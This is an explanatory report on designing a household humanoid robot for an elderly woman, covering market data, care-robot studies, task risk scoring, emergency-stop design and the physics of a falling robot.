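# Designing a Beneficial Humanoid Robot: Its Job, Its Appearance and the Rules That Keep It from Doing Harm

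## What humanoid robots are and what makes one beneficial

A humanoid robot has a roughly human form, usually with a torso, two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. *Humanoid robots*, an IEEE topic page, traces the research from Japan in the 1980s through Honda's ASIMO and Sony's QRIO in the 1990s and early 2000s. Companies now sell humanoids, mostly to laboratories, event organisers and factories running trials, and a few makers take orders from private households.

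Definitions of a humanoid robot vary a little. The International Federation of Robotics' infographic *Humanoid Robots* (2025) defines one by its human-like appearance (typically two arms with hands, two legs, a torso and a head) and its ability to do tasks in an unmodified environment designed for humans. The federation does not require legs when it counts humanoid robots. Under the criteria in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, a machine on wheels qualifies if it looks human and works autonomously in a place designed for people.

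The engineering case for the human shape is that a robot with a human-like body can, in principle, use stairs, narrow doorways and tool handles as they are. A conventional industrial robot works best when engineers build the whole production line around it, but most car plants are laid out for people. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* reports that the rebuilding often costs more than the robot itself. Few people will rebuild a kitchen to suit a robot either.

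This shows that a human shape would be convenient, but not that it is the cheapest way to get a job done. Robot arms cost less, work more reliably and are already widely used in industry, and some of the analysts in Reuters' *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) doubt that a general-purpose humanoid makes economic sense beside them. One analyst, Poe Zhao, sees a niche in homes and care facilities because of their stairs, doors and tools, but expects the near-term market to stay with "dangerous, repetitive and structured work". Aaron Prather, who led an IEEE study group on humanoid standards, wrote in *IEEE Humanoid Report of Future Standards Development* (2025) that the promise of one body for almost any setting "largely remains unfulfilled".

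### Planning, moving and staying upright

The software in such a robot has two parts. The planner is the AI model that interprets the scene and the request and decides what the robot should do next, and the controller turns that decision into balanced movement. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian maker Figure, describes one version. Its planner takes in the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter" and gives the controller a goal that doesn't specify footsteps. The controller consists of two networks. One combines the goal with readings from cameras, touch sensors and joints to set a target for every joint 200 times a second. The other follows those targets and keeps the robot balanced, 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this balancing network in simulation on over 1,000 hours of human motion data, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. The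 split matters for safety because the planner can take rules in ordinary language about things like bowls and grandchildren, while the controller works with joint angles and forces. Limits on speed or grip force therefore have to act on the movement itself.

Most legged humanoids are dynamically stable, meaning that they stay upright only by constant powered balancing. A two-legged robot has a tall body over a small footprint, so it must keep making small corrections to stay on its feet, as a person does, and it falls if it loses power. The simplest safety device in industry, a stop button that removes power, can therefore cause an accident. How much harm the fall does depends on the robot's weight and height and on who is standing next to it.

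### Production, prices and work in late 2026

China makes nearly all of the world's humanoid robots. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (Zhang, 2026) reports the industry ministry's count of more than 400 models and over 40,000 robots by the end of June 2026, with more than 100,000 expected for the year. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (China Economic Net, 2026) puts shipments in the first half alone at over 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total.

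Private trackers' figures imply about half the industry body's 40,000. In Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, the research firm Smart Analytics Global credits the Chinese maker AgiBot with about 8,400 robots and 44 percent of the market, which implies some 19,000 worldwide. Counterpoint Research, in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, puts AgiBot at 9,700 and 43.1 percent, which implies about 22,500. The lag between building a robot and selling it can't explain a gap that large. Unitree, another big Chinese maker, built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, a difference of less than a tenth. The counters probably disagree about which machines are humanoids, but that is a guess, since the industry body did not disclose its method. Estimates for 2025 vary just as widely, from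 the federation's 7,000 (which leaves out consumer and military robots) to Omdia's 13,000 in Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026) and about 20,000 from Bank of America's analysts.

Production is a poor guide to how many robots do useful work. Alex Zhou, whose company LinkerBot makes robot hands, estimated that about 20,000 robots were installed in 2025 and that the number really working was in the low thousands, according to iDNES.cz's *Roboti už běhají, zvládnou i kung-fu*. Most of the rest entertained people or showed off the technology. Liu and He (2026), in *China's humanoid robots have captivated the world*, interviewed a livestreamer in Hangzhou who calls today's robots "basically oversized toys" and rents out a humanoid at 3,000 yuan ($443) a day for exhibitions and the occasional marriage proposal.

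The prices of humanoid robots now overlap with those of household goods. PrimeBOT's two personal robots start at 19,999 yuan, about $3,000. A product-liability litigator writing on Mondaq lists Unitree's R1 at $4,900. The American company 1X charges $20,000 for its home robot NEO, or $499 a month, and advanced models from other makers cost more than $100,000. The United States banned imports of new Chinese humanoids in July 2026, which limits the choice for American buyers.

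The best-documented factory job is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over ten months in 2025, a Figure 02 robot positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, helping to build over 30,000 cars, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. It placed a part about every 50 seconds, repeating one task in an area where BMW had put up extra barriers. It is hard to tell whether this is fast, because carmakers publish almost nothing on how long a person takes. BMW has also been piloting AEON, a 60-kilogram humanoid on wheels, on battery assembly in Leipzig since the summer, according to *BMW Aktie*, an article on an investor site. Agility Robotics claims 65,000 hours of commercial operation for its tote-handling robot Digit, Geekweek's *Praca na taśmie produkcyjnej* reports. Still, the carmakers' pilots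 involve "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots", the federation's secretary general told Reuters.

Homes are harder because every one is different. In September 2026 Figure published results from 30 homes that had contributed no training data to its Helix 2.5 model. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and put them away, or make a bed, and it completed the whole task 56 percent of the time. The rate was 9 percent for an otherwise comparable model without pretraining on human behaviour, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports. Progress is quick, but small error rates compound over long chores. Figure's earlier dishwasher demonstration took 61 actions in a row. If each action succeeded 99 percent of the time and the robot could not correct mistakes, it would complete the whole run only about 54 percent of the time ($0.99^{61} \approx 0.54$).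 To complete 99 runs in 100, it could make only about one mistake in 6,000 actions. Real robots do recover from some mistakes, which improves these odds, but they can't recover from others, such as dropping a glass.

Private buyers get something more modest. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, promise laundry folding, shelf organising and tidying, with a human expert guiding the robot remotely through chores it doesn't know. In an early press test described in SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, NEO was steered by a person throughout. It needed over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. 1X, which makes NEO, has blocked cooking for the first owners. In May 2026 it planned to make its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver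 humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker that also makes a humanoid, will consider homes only one to two years after success in shops. Its co-president names safety around children, older people and pets among the difficulties, in Exame's *Robô humanoide da Xpeng* (2026).

### An example household and four terms

A home-help robot would meet both children and older people. For example, a company might offer an 82-year-old woman who lives alone a humanoid robot to help around the house. She is unsteady on her feet and takes pills every day, and her daughter and four-year-old grandchild visit every week.

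Engineers use four terms for what could go wrong there, and everyday speech tends to blur them:

- A hazard is a possible source of injury or loss. The robot's grip, strong enough to lift a full saucepan, is a hazard even on days when nothing happens.
- Harm is the injury or loss itself, such as the grandchild's crushed finger.
- Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A robot that hands the woman a double dose of a heart drug once in five years may pose a larger risk than one that breaks a cup every week.
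- Foreseeable misuse is use the designer did not intend but can expect from ordinary human behaviour. The maker meant the robot's arm for carrying laundry, and the woman grabs it to pull herself out of a chair. An unsteady person will hold on to whatever is nearest.

A litigator writing on Mondaq says makers should warn buyers that a robot might topple, grip too hard or fail to tell a child from an adult. The litigator also raises the loss of privacy when a home robot records guests "who never agreed to anything."

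### Putting "beneficial" to the test

A beneficial robot must help people as well as avoid harming them, since a robot that is never switched on is safe but useless. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, however, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, and fewer with security, standards or social and ethical effects. "Beneficial" is vaguer than "safe", but four questions make it possible to check whether a robot is beneficial.

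- Who gains? The answer should be a person. The woman may gain help, the daughter peace of mind and the maker training data from a real home, and a maker can easily mistake the last two for the first.
- By what measure? Missed and doubled doses per month would do for the pills. For housework it might be hours she no longer spends on chores she dislikes, which means somebody has to ask her which ones those are.
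- Compared with which alternative? "No help at all" is too easy a rival. The fair comparison for the pills is a dispenser with an alarm. For cleaning it may be a few hours of hired help. Maule, in *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?*, describes a San Francisco start-up, Tau Robotics, that sends out cleaning robots at $30 an hour, and at that rate NEO's $499 a month would buy nearly 17 hours of cleaning with no robot living in the house.
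- Who else bears a cost? The daughter may become the robot's unpaid technician. A care worker may lose paid hours, or may be glad to lose the heavy lifting. The grandchild shares a floor with a machine that somebody else chose, and a neighbour who drops in ends up on camera.

With these answers, the company might claim that over six months the woman will miss fewer doses than she did with an alarmed dispenser and fall no more often, and that her daughter will spend no more time on the robot than she used to spend on the pills. The claim is worth writing down because it could be tested and found false.

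Existing evidence addresses only part of what makes a humanoid robot beneficial. Market Business News cites a 2025 review of 41 studies of robots supporting people in later life, which found benefits for depression and quality of life along with concerns about usability and safety. The studies covered emotional support, communication, physical assistance and health management, so a maker can't assume their results apply to a humanoid that folds towels.

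There is good reason to let the woman pick some of the measures, because a count of missed doses won't show that she likes having the robot around, or that she might prefer to fold her own towels badly. This is a weaker reason to drop measurement altogether, since that would leave only the maker's enthusiasm to judge the robot by. The questions also don't settle how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. It seems right to limit harm to the grandchild more strictly than inconvenience to the woman, since she accepted the robot and the child had no say.

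Designers influence the answers by choosing the robot's job, its body and appearance, and the rules that govern its behaviour. In this house, for instance, they decide whether the robot touches the pills at all, whether it has legs or wheels, how human it looks, and what it does when the four-year-old tells it to open the medicine cupboard.

Even when designers make each of these choices well and with good intentions, three harms can follow. Over-trust is relying on the robot more than its reliability justifies. After the robot has given her the right pills two hundred mornings in a row, the woman stops checking them. Deception is causing a false belief about what the robot is, can do, feels or records, whether or not anyone intended it. She may come to think that the robot worries about her because it asks how she slept. Dependence is practical or emotional reliance that leaves a person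 worse off or unable to manage without the robot. Because the robot carries everything for her, she walks less, and when it goes away for repair she can no longer carry a full kettle across the kitchen.

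## Choosing the job

The first thing a designer should write is the job scope: a statement of which tasks the robot does, where, for whom and under what conditions, and which it never does. It comes before any choice of body or face, because the tasks decide how strong the robot must be and how close it has to come to people. Writing one takes five steps:

1. State the need without mentioning a robot.
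2. Compare a humanoid with a simpler device and with human help.
3. Write the operating conditions.
4. List the foreseeable misuse.
5. Sort the tasks into allowed, allowed with a person present, and excluded.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation already obliges manufacturers to do something like the last three. A manufacturer must set the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer must then identify the hazards, estimate each risk from its severity and probability, and reduce the risks that are too high. For machines whose behaviour can change as they learn, the control system must also keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", which is a problem for a maker who advertises a robot that can do anything around the house. But none of these steps requires the manufacturer to ask whether the customer would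 be better off with a cheaper device or a person.

The job also determines which safety standard applies. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the international standard for personal care robots, covers three types (mobile servants, physical assistants and person carriers) and excludes industrial robots and medical devices. A robot that carries laundry is a mobile servant. If it also supports the woman's weight as she stands up, it is doing a physical assistant's work. ISO's *Robotics*, a replacement that covers service robots in general, had reached its final draft by mid-2026.

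### Stating the need

The 82-year-old woman needs to take the right pills at the right time, have clean clothes and warm meals, keep the floor clear of things she could trip on, and get out of her chair without falling. A robot doesn't count as one of her needs. Her daughter's need to worry less goes on a separate line, because a camera in the living room might meet it at the mother's expense.

*Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) lists requirements for robots that support frail people. These include working in small, cluttered rooms without alterations to the house and being good value for people on modest incomes. The robot should also do more on days when its user is unwell and less on good days, since relying on it too much may make a frail person frailer.

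The alarmed pill dispenser is a cheaper alternative to the humanoid, and the other needs have alternatives too. A robot vacuum and a long-handled grabber deal with most of the floor, hired help can do the laundry, and a delivery service can bring meals. Grab rails, a carer's arm, or a riser chair, which tilts to lift the person sitting in it, can help with standing up. Each of these is probably a better choice for its own task than a $20,000 robot, but the makers would reply that the fair comparison is with all of them together.

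### One general machine or several simple ones

Makers' first argument for humanoid robots is that the human shape fits existing buildings. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Peggy Johnson, chief executive of Agility Robotics, says "the world is built for humans". In a home, there is also a financial argument, because one robot spreads its cost over dozens of chores and a software update can add another without new hardware. One robot also takes up less room than five separate machines, and unlike a pill dispenser, it might cope with a need nobody foresaw when buying it.

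This is a good argument if the robot does each chore well enough, and so far it often doesn't. Sandoval (2026), in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*, points out that specialised machines still do better at fiddly jobs such as folding laundry. The general machine also poses a safety risk that its makers seldom mention. It needs arms strong enough for the heaviest task on its list, and those arms could hurt someone even when the robot is only reminding them about a pill.

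Radka, Layne and Cakmak, in *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, asked potential users directly. In two online studies at the University of Washington, 76 people looked at AI-generated pictures of robots helping older adults with eight tasks. Each task had a picture of a humanoid and a picture of a special-purpose robot. The 40 people in the first study chose between them, or said that either or neither would do:

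| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Medications | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Getting about | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Overall | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

The overall preference for special-purpose robots is weak, since a gap of three people could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider in the second study (58 percent against about 36), but that study had only 36 people. The differences between tasks are more informative. Special-purpose robots were clearly preferred for medications, getting about, stairs and vacuuming, and for all four the picture resembled something already on sale: a pill device, a powered wheelchair, a stairlift and a robot vacuum. For dressing, cooking and laundry,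 the alternative to the humanoid was a speculative robot arm, and the humanoid did better. So people may have been choosing the product they could imagine working, regardless of its shape.

Participants called special-purpose robots cheaper, more reliable and less intrusive, and humanoids bulky and unnecessary for simple jobs. They worried that a humanoid carrying someone upstairs might stumble or run out of battery, and one wrote that they would "absolutely not in a million years want this". Several disliked the humanoid's blank black face, which reminded one participant of a security camera. For eating, dressing and cooking, participants preferred a human to either kind of robot.

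The studies have serious limits, which Radka and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The average participant was about 40 and imagining old age from a picture. The researchers also told participants to assume that regulators had approved every robot after extensive testing, which removes the main worry a real buyer would have. When the researchers asked a panel of six people with disabilities whether they would like a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks, all six said no. One compared the idea to building a self-driving car by putting a humanoid in the driver's seat. The panel was very small, but its members knew far more about needing help than the online participants did.

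Willingness also varies with age. A 2025 survey led by Sayuri Suwa at Chiba University in Japan analysed answers from 1,122 actual or potential users of home-care robots and 83 developers. People under 65 were the most willing to use one, both for themselves and for a relative. In the example household, the daughter may well be keener than her mother, and a company that interviews whoever is paying will get the daughter's view. About 80 percent of users would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40 to 50 percent would share them with robotics companies. The survey covered home-care robots in general, so it can't show whether people want humanoid ones.

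### Whether care robots help in practice

Japanese nursing homes provide the best field evidence, because the government has subsidised care robots there for a decade. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) examines early adoption in 2017. Homes that buy robots may differ from other homes in many ways, so a simple comparison could mislead. The study therefore uses differences in how many robots each prefecture planned to subsidise, which led some homes to buy robots for reasons unrelated to how well they were run.

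Adopting robots made it easier for nursing homes to keep staff and raised the number of care workers by 28 percent and nurses by 39 percent, according to *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Stanford's Asia-Pacific Research Center. All of the growth was in flexible, often part-time jobs. Those effects look too large to come from the robots alone. A research brief from the Cato Institute reports that in later surveys of nursing homes, from 2020 and 2022, doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with only about 3 percent more caregiving staff.

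The later surveys also covered quality of care. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, found that robot adoption was associated with less use of restraints, fewer pressure ulcers (sores from lying too long in one position) and a shift of staff effort towards "human touch" tasks. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024) reports reductions of 26 percent in pressure ulcers and 7 percent in night-time falls. The robots may not have caused these differences, since a well-run home might both buy robots and turn its residents more often.

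Most of the benefit came from monitoring systems, such as sensors that alert staff when a resident has left the bed. According to the Cato brief, robots that helped residents move about were associated with more falls. This may be because homes with more unsteady residents bought more of these robots. The brief suggests instead that vulnerable people got into trouble while trying to become more mobile with new technology. Either way, the finding is a bad sign for a robot meant to help an unsteady woman out of a chair.

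James Wright, an anthropologist, saw much less benefit. For the book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), Wright spent seven months in one care home while it tried out a lifting robot called Hug, a robot seal called Paro and the humanoid Pepper. In AAGE's interview *Relatives and Robots*, Wright says the machines made extra work for staff, who had to clean, store, update and move them. The care workers rejected Hug more firmly than any other robot, even though over 80 percent of them reported back pain. This was partly because they felt it was disrespectful to lift people by machine, "like a piece of luggage" as one put it. Hundt (2024), in a review of the book titled *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, adds that staff had to move Hug into place before every lift and that it could block the corridors.

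Wright's evidence comes from one home and from machines that are now several years old. Hundt also argues that the book underrates Paro, because it relies on what carers thought of one resident's attachment to the seal and gives little of the resident's own view. Still, the statistics and the fieldwork conflict less than they seem to. A bed sensor needs almost no attention once installed, whereas Hug needed attention every time it was used. The same care home later bought robot vacuums and kept them, because they did a job the staff didn't want and left the residents alone. Eggleston and colleagues note that few studies have shown care robots consistently reducing staff workload.

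A humanoid would need more looking after than Hug did, and a private home has no staff to do it. Until a trial shows otherwise, the working assumption should be that the robot would create work for the daughter in the example household. Hundt's main methodological demand is to assess alternatives that don't use a robot. This is the second step of the procedure, and the one a company selling robots is most likely to skip.

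Newer trials with human-shaped robots are small and measure reactions more than benefits. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance by a Humanoid Robot*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) had a wheeled robot accompany 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a ten-metre path. Participants walked without contact, held the robot's wrist, linked arms with it, or rested a forearm on its arm. They felt safest and most comfortable holding the wrist or resting the forearm, although sensors showed slightly raised stress while they were with the robot. An experimenter steered the robot from two metres behind, at no more than 0.5 metres per second, less than half the participants' normal walking speed. The trial shows that fit older people will accept a robot's arm, but the participants were healthy and not frail, and none of them needed the arm to stay upright.

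### A factory job for comparison

Factory jobs for humanoids can be narrow and kept apart from people. In the McKinsey interview, Johnson describes Agility's tote-handling Digit as a robot of about 73 kilograms that lifts about 16, works for 50 minutes, then charges for ten, and stays inside a waist-high enclosure that keeps people out. BMW's welding job in Spartanburg was similar, with one task and a barrier. The staff around such robots are trained, the totes are much alike, and a supervisor can tell from the daily count whether the robot is worth keeping. If it stops, work on the line is delayed. Even so, Johnson says the robots take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that humanoids shouldn't roam factories, "let alone our homes", until they can recognise people and behave safely near them.

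The benefit to workers is plausible, since moving totes all day is repetitive and causes injuries, but Johnson gives no injury figures. The evidence from factories is mostly about output.

Still, a designer can pick household tasks that resemble the factory tote job. Laundry comes closest because the objects are soft, nobody needs to be in the room, and a failure leaves a damp towel on the floor. Helping someone stand has none of the features that make factory work manageable.

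### Conditions and misuse

The operating conditions turn "helps around the house" into something a tester could check. In this example, they might be as follows. The robot works only on the ground floor and never on stairs. It does chores when the woman is sitting down or in another room, and it stops and stays still when the grandchild comes into the room. It carries no more than a laundry basket. Only the woman and her daughter can give it tasks. If the network fails, it leaves its task unfinished and parks against a wall. Each condition makes the robot somewhat less useful. For instance, it will do no chores in the living room during the weekly visit, when the daughter might most like to see it working.

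The misuse list comes from imagining tired, hurried people in that house. Besides pulling herself up by the robot's arm, the woman will ask it to get her tablets from the bottle because the dispenser's lid is stiff. Her daughter will ask it to watch the child for two minutes while she fetches something from the car. The child will try to ride on it. This is all ordinary behaviour, and calling it "improper use" in the manual doesn't deal with it. The Machinery Regulation also requires the company to remove hazards by design if possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn the user about what remains.

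### Scoring the seven tasks

The final step is to sort the tasks, and scores make the sorting easier to argue about. In this scheme each task gets three numbers:

- Severity runs from 1 (a nuisance or a broken object) through 2 (a minor injury) and 3 (an injury that needs hospital treatment) to 4 (a threat to life).
- Likelihood runs from 1 (once in a hundred years or less) through 2 (about once in ten years) and 3 (about once a year) to 4 (ten times a year or more), all for one household.
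- Reversibility runs from 1 (she is fine within days) through 2 (recovery takes weeks or months) to 3 (the damage may be permanent).

The total is the sum of the likelihood and severity scores. Many risk tables multiply the two, but each step in likelihood here is a factor of ten, so adding the scores is like adding logarithms. That works only if each step in severity is also roughly a factor of ten, which is debatable.

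A task is allowed if it scores 6 or less once limits are applied. A task that scores higher needs a person present. The designer excludes a higher-scoring task if nobody suitable can be there when it matters, if that person's presence would make the robot pointless, or if a simpler device does the job. The scores are judgements for this one household, and another team might score several tasks a point higher or lower.

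| Task | Harm to avoid | Before limits | Main limit | After limits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking things off the floor | She trips over the crouching robot | 3+2+2 = 7 | Works only while she is seated or elsewhere | 3+1+2 = 6 | Allowed |
| Laundry | Burn from an iron, fall over a basket | 3+2+2 = 7 | No ironing, no stairs | 2+1+1 = 4 | Allowed |
| Pill reminders | She skips or repeats a dose | 3+2+2 = 7 | Repeats the dispenser's alarm, never judges whether a dose is due | 3+1+2 = 6 | Allowed |
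| Handing over pills | Wrong drug or several doses at once | 4+3+2 = 9 | Daughter checks every pill | 4+2+2 = 8 | Excluded |
| Helping her stand | She falls | 4+3+3 = 10 | Trained carer within reach | 4+1+3 = 8 | Person present |
| Cooking on a hob | Fire or scald | 4+2+3 = 9 | Adult stays in the kitchen | 4+1+3 = 8 | Excluded |
| Minding the grandchild | Child badly hurt with no adult watching | 4+2+3 = 9 | Adult stays in the room | 4+1+3 = 8 | Excluded |

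The two pill tasks sound alike but differ greatly in how well they suit a robot. If the robot hands over pills once a day and is right 99.9 percent of the time, which would be superb by current standards, it makes a mistake about once every two years and nine months. A daughter who visits weekly can't check each day's dose, and a locked dispenser can provide it without a robot.

Cooking on the hob is an unsuitable job because the adult most likely to supervise it is the daughter, who brings a four-year-old with her. Minding the child is also unsuitable because an adult who stays in the room is already doing it.

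Two jobs should be excluded without scoring. One is carrying her up or down stairs, because a single stumble could kill her. The other is noticing whether she is getting ill. Carers often notice small changes in someone's behaviour before a health crisis, as Hundt relates from Wright's fieldwork, and no robot in that fieldwork could do so. If the family cancelled a carer's visit because the robot was there, those changes could be missed.

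The scores are per household, but a maker has to consider all its customers. A likelihood of 1 means at most one event in a hundred years in this house. With 10,000 robots in homes, there could still be a hundred such events a year, so even the allowed tasks need monitoring after release.

### Why the most valuable task is among the riskiest

Of the seven, helping her stand would probably change her life most, because she can't get to the toilet, the kitchen or the front door without first getting up. About half of older people in long-term care have trouble rising safely on their own, and roughly 10 percent of falls there happen while someone is trying to stand up, according to UNSW's *How Videos Of Falls Can Guide The Prevention Of Falls* (2023).

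The risk comes from the same facts. She needs help because she can't recover her balance, so she can't catch herself if the robot fails as she gets up. The risk also adds up because she gets up so often. If she does so 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and the robot lets her fall once in 10,000 rises, she will fall about every 16 months because of it.

Refusing the task also carries risk, because she already gets up alone and sometimes falls. Merck Manuals' *Falls in Older Adults* (2025) reports that at least one in four older adults falls each year. If she, being unsteady, falls once a year, and a tenth of her falls happen while rising, as in long-term care, she falls while rising once every ten years. Even a robot that prevented all of those falls would have to fail less than once in 73,000 rises to make her safer.

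Nobody has evidence of a failure rate close to 1 in 73,000. The 24 volunteers in the walking trial made a total of 192 round trips with the robot. If none of them had fallen, a standard statistical rule (divide three by the number of trials) would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 64, and only for fit people walking. Showing a rate below 1 in 73,000 would take around 219,000 rises without a fall. A hundred people could do that many in about four months, so such a trial is possible, but each of them would need a carer at their side throughout.

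Designing the support itself is also hard. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) treats sitting down and standing up as benchmark tasks for humanoids because the robot must give enough support without giving too much. Simpler machines are further along. *DRBA* (2026) describes a wheeled rehabilitation robot with a folding seat that lifts the user and a compliant arm that steadies the pelvis, but it is a clinic machine. *CART-MPC* (2025) concludes that a large gap remains between what people need when moving from bed to chair and what robots can offer. For now, a riser chair and a grab rail are better when she is alone.

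The numbers improve when a visiting carer is within reach, because the carer can catch her and the robot helps with perhaps ten rises a week instead of 140. *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026), which covers robots that run chair-stand tests with older adults, suggests further precautions, such as doing one trial stand first and letting the robot skip the test if the person feels unsafe. Requiring a carer makes the task acceptable, but it also removes most of the benefit to the woman, because a carer who is there anyway could often help her up by hand. The robot would then mainly relieve the carer's back.

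She may also reach for the robot even if its job excludes unsupervised help. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, probably about half as much as she does, so it could fall with her if she pulls on its arm to get out of her chair.

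## Choosing the body

Three jobs remain for the robot in the 82-year-old's house: picking things up off the floor, doing laundry and giving pill reminders. None of them takes much height or strength, so the robot can be short and light. This makes it safer, because height and weight largely determine how badly people nearby could be hurt when something goes wrong.

### Why an emergency stop can cause a fall

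When someone presses the emergency stop on a fixed robot arm, switches cut the power, and the arm stops and stays still without electricity or software. Engineers call this immediate removal of power a Category 0 stop. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a reference design from their employer, Siemens. In that design, the two switches that cut the power fail dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours, or once in nearly 80,000 years of continuous running.

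The same switches would make a dynamically stable robot fall. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because machinery safety rules are based on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. In a home, whoever presses the button will probably be standing close enough for the robot to fall on them. That person may well be the four-year-old, if she can reach the button.

The usual remedy is to keep the power on while the robot stops. Agility's warehouse robot Digit has worked this way since 2025, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Ding and colleagues tried it with a Unitree G1 moving small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to reach a balanced stand, or at most about 1.1 seconds including the time to detect a person and send the signal. They also broke the wireless link in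 four different ways, three times each, and the robot stopped without toppling every time. Twelve successful trials rule out only failure rates above about one in four. The researchers could calculate a failure rate for devices like their sensors and safety controller, but not for the robot's balancing software.

A robot with one foot in the air also has to put it down before it can stop, and a very abrupt halt can tip it over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes always keeping the robot in states from which a backup controller could bring it to a stable stand. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) deals with states outside that range, such as a fast run or a moment with both feet off the floor, where forcing the robot to stop upright can be worse than letting it fall in a controlled way. Its method brought a simulated G1 to a stand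 from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states. A robot that only walks slowly around a house should do better, though it could still fall.

### How hard a falling robot lands

A simple model gives the scale of the danger. Treat the robot as a uniform rigid rod of mass $m$ and height $L$ that tips over about its foot. Its centre of mass starts at half its height, so the energy available in the fall is

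$$E = \frac{mgL}{2}$$

where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². A rod turning about one end has a moment of inertia of $mL^2/3$. When the rod lands, all the energy has gone into rotation, so

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{mL^2}{3}\,\omega^2 = \frac{mgL}{2}$$

This gives a rotation rate of $\omega = \sqrt{3g/L}$, and the top of the robot hits the floor at $\omega L = \sqrt{3gL}$.

People are rarely lying on the floor when a robot falls on them, so its speed higher up matters too. When the top of the robot has fallen to a height $h$, it is moving at $\sqrt{3g(L-h)}$. In the table, $h$ is 1.2 metres for the head of the woman sitting in a chair and 1.0 metre for the head of the standing child. The largest robot is Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) gives its weight as 128.8 kg and its height as 1.8 metres.

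| Robot | Energy | Speed of top at the floor | At the seated woman's head | At the child's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kg, 1.3 m | 191 J | 6.2 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 3.0 m/s |
| 70 kg, 1.7 m | 584 J | 7.1 m/s | 3.8 m/s | 4.5 m/s |
| Digit 5 | 1,137 J | 7.3 m/s | 4.2 m/s | 4.9 m/s |

A robot's weight doesn't affect how fast it falls. The 30 kg robot has a third of the 70 kg robot's energy, but its top hits the floor at almost the same speed. Height matters much more when the robot falls on someone sitting down, because a robot only slightly taller than the seated person has barely begun to fall when it reaches them. At that moment, the 30 kg robot has about 15 J of energy and the 70 kg robot has about 172 J.

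The fall is also quick. A 1.7-metre rod starting from a lean of 5 degrees takes about 1.2 seconds to reach the floor. An unsteady woman of 82 is unlikely to notice the fall and step aside in that time.

The model leaves out much of what happens in a real fall. A real robot's knees and hips fold, which usually slows the landing, and it may put out an arm. But a battery high in the chest, walking speed and a basket of washing all add energy. A glancing blow transfers much less energy than a direct one, and a hard corner does more damage than a flat chest plate. The numbers are therefore good for comparing bodies but not for predicting injuries.

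### Ways to avoid the fall or soften it

The robot could get down before it loses power. If the 70 kg robot is at half its height when it tips, the energy halves to 292 J and the top lands at 5.0 m/s. If it reaches a stable squat or sits down, the power can be cut safely without a fall. To do this reliably, the robot must reserve some battery charge for the last crouch. When there is no time to crouch, it can fold at the knees and drop roughly where it stands, which is better than toppling over at full length. However, folding legs can trap small fingers, and people can trip over a crouching robot.

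A wheeled base avoids most of this problem. With three or more wheels set well apart, the robot stays upright without power, so an ordinary emergency stop works. Some robots balance on two wheels, and they fall just as legged ones do. A wheeled robot has trouble with door sills and thick rugs and can't climb stairs, but this household's operating conditions already rule out stairs.

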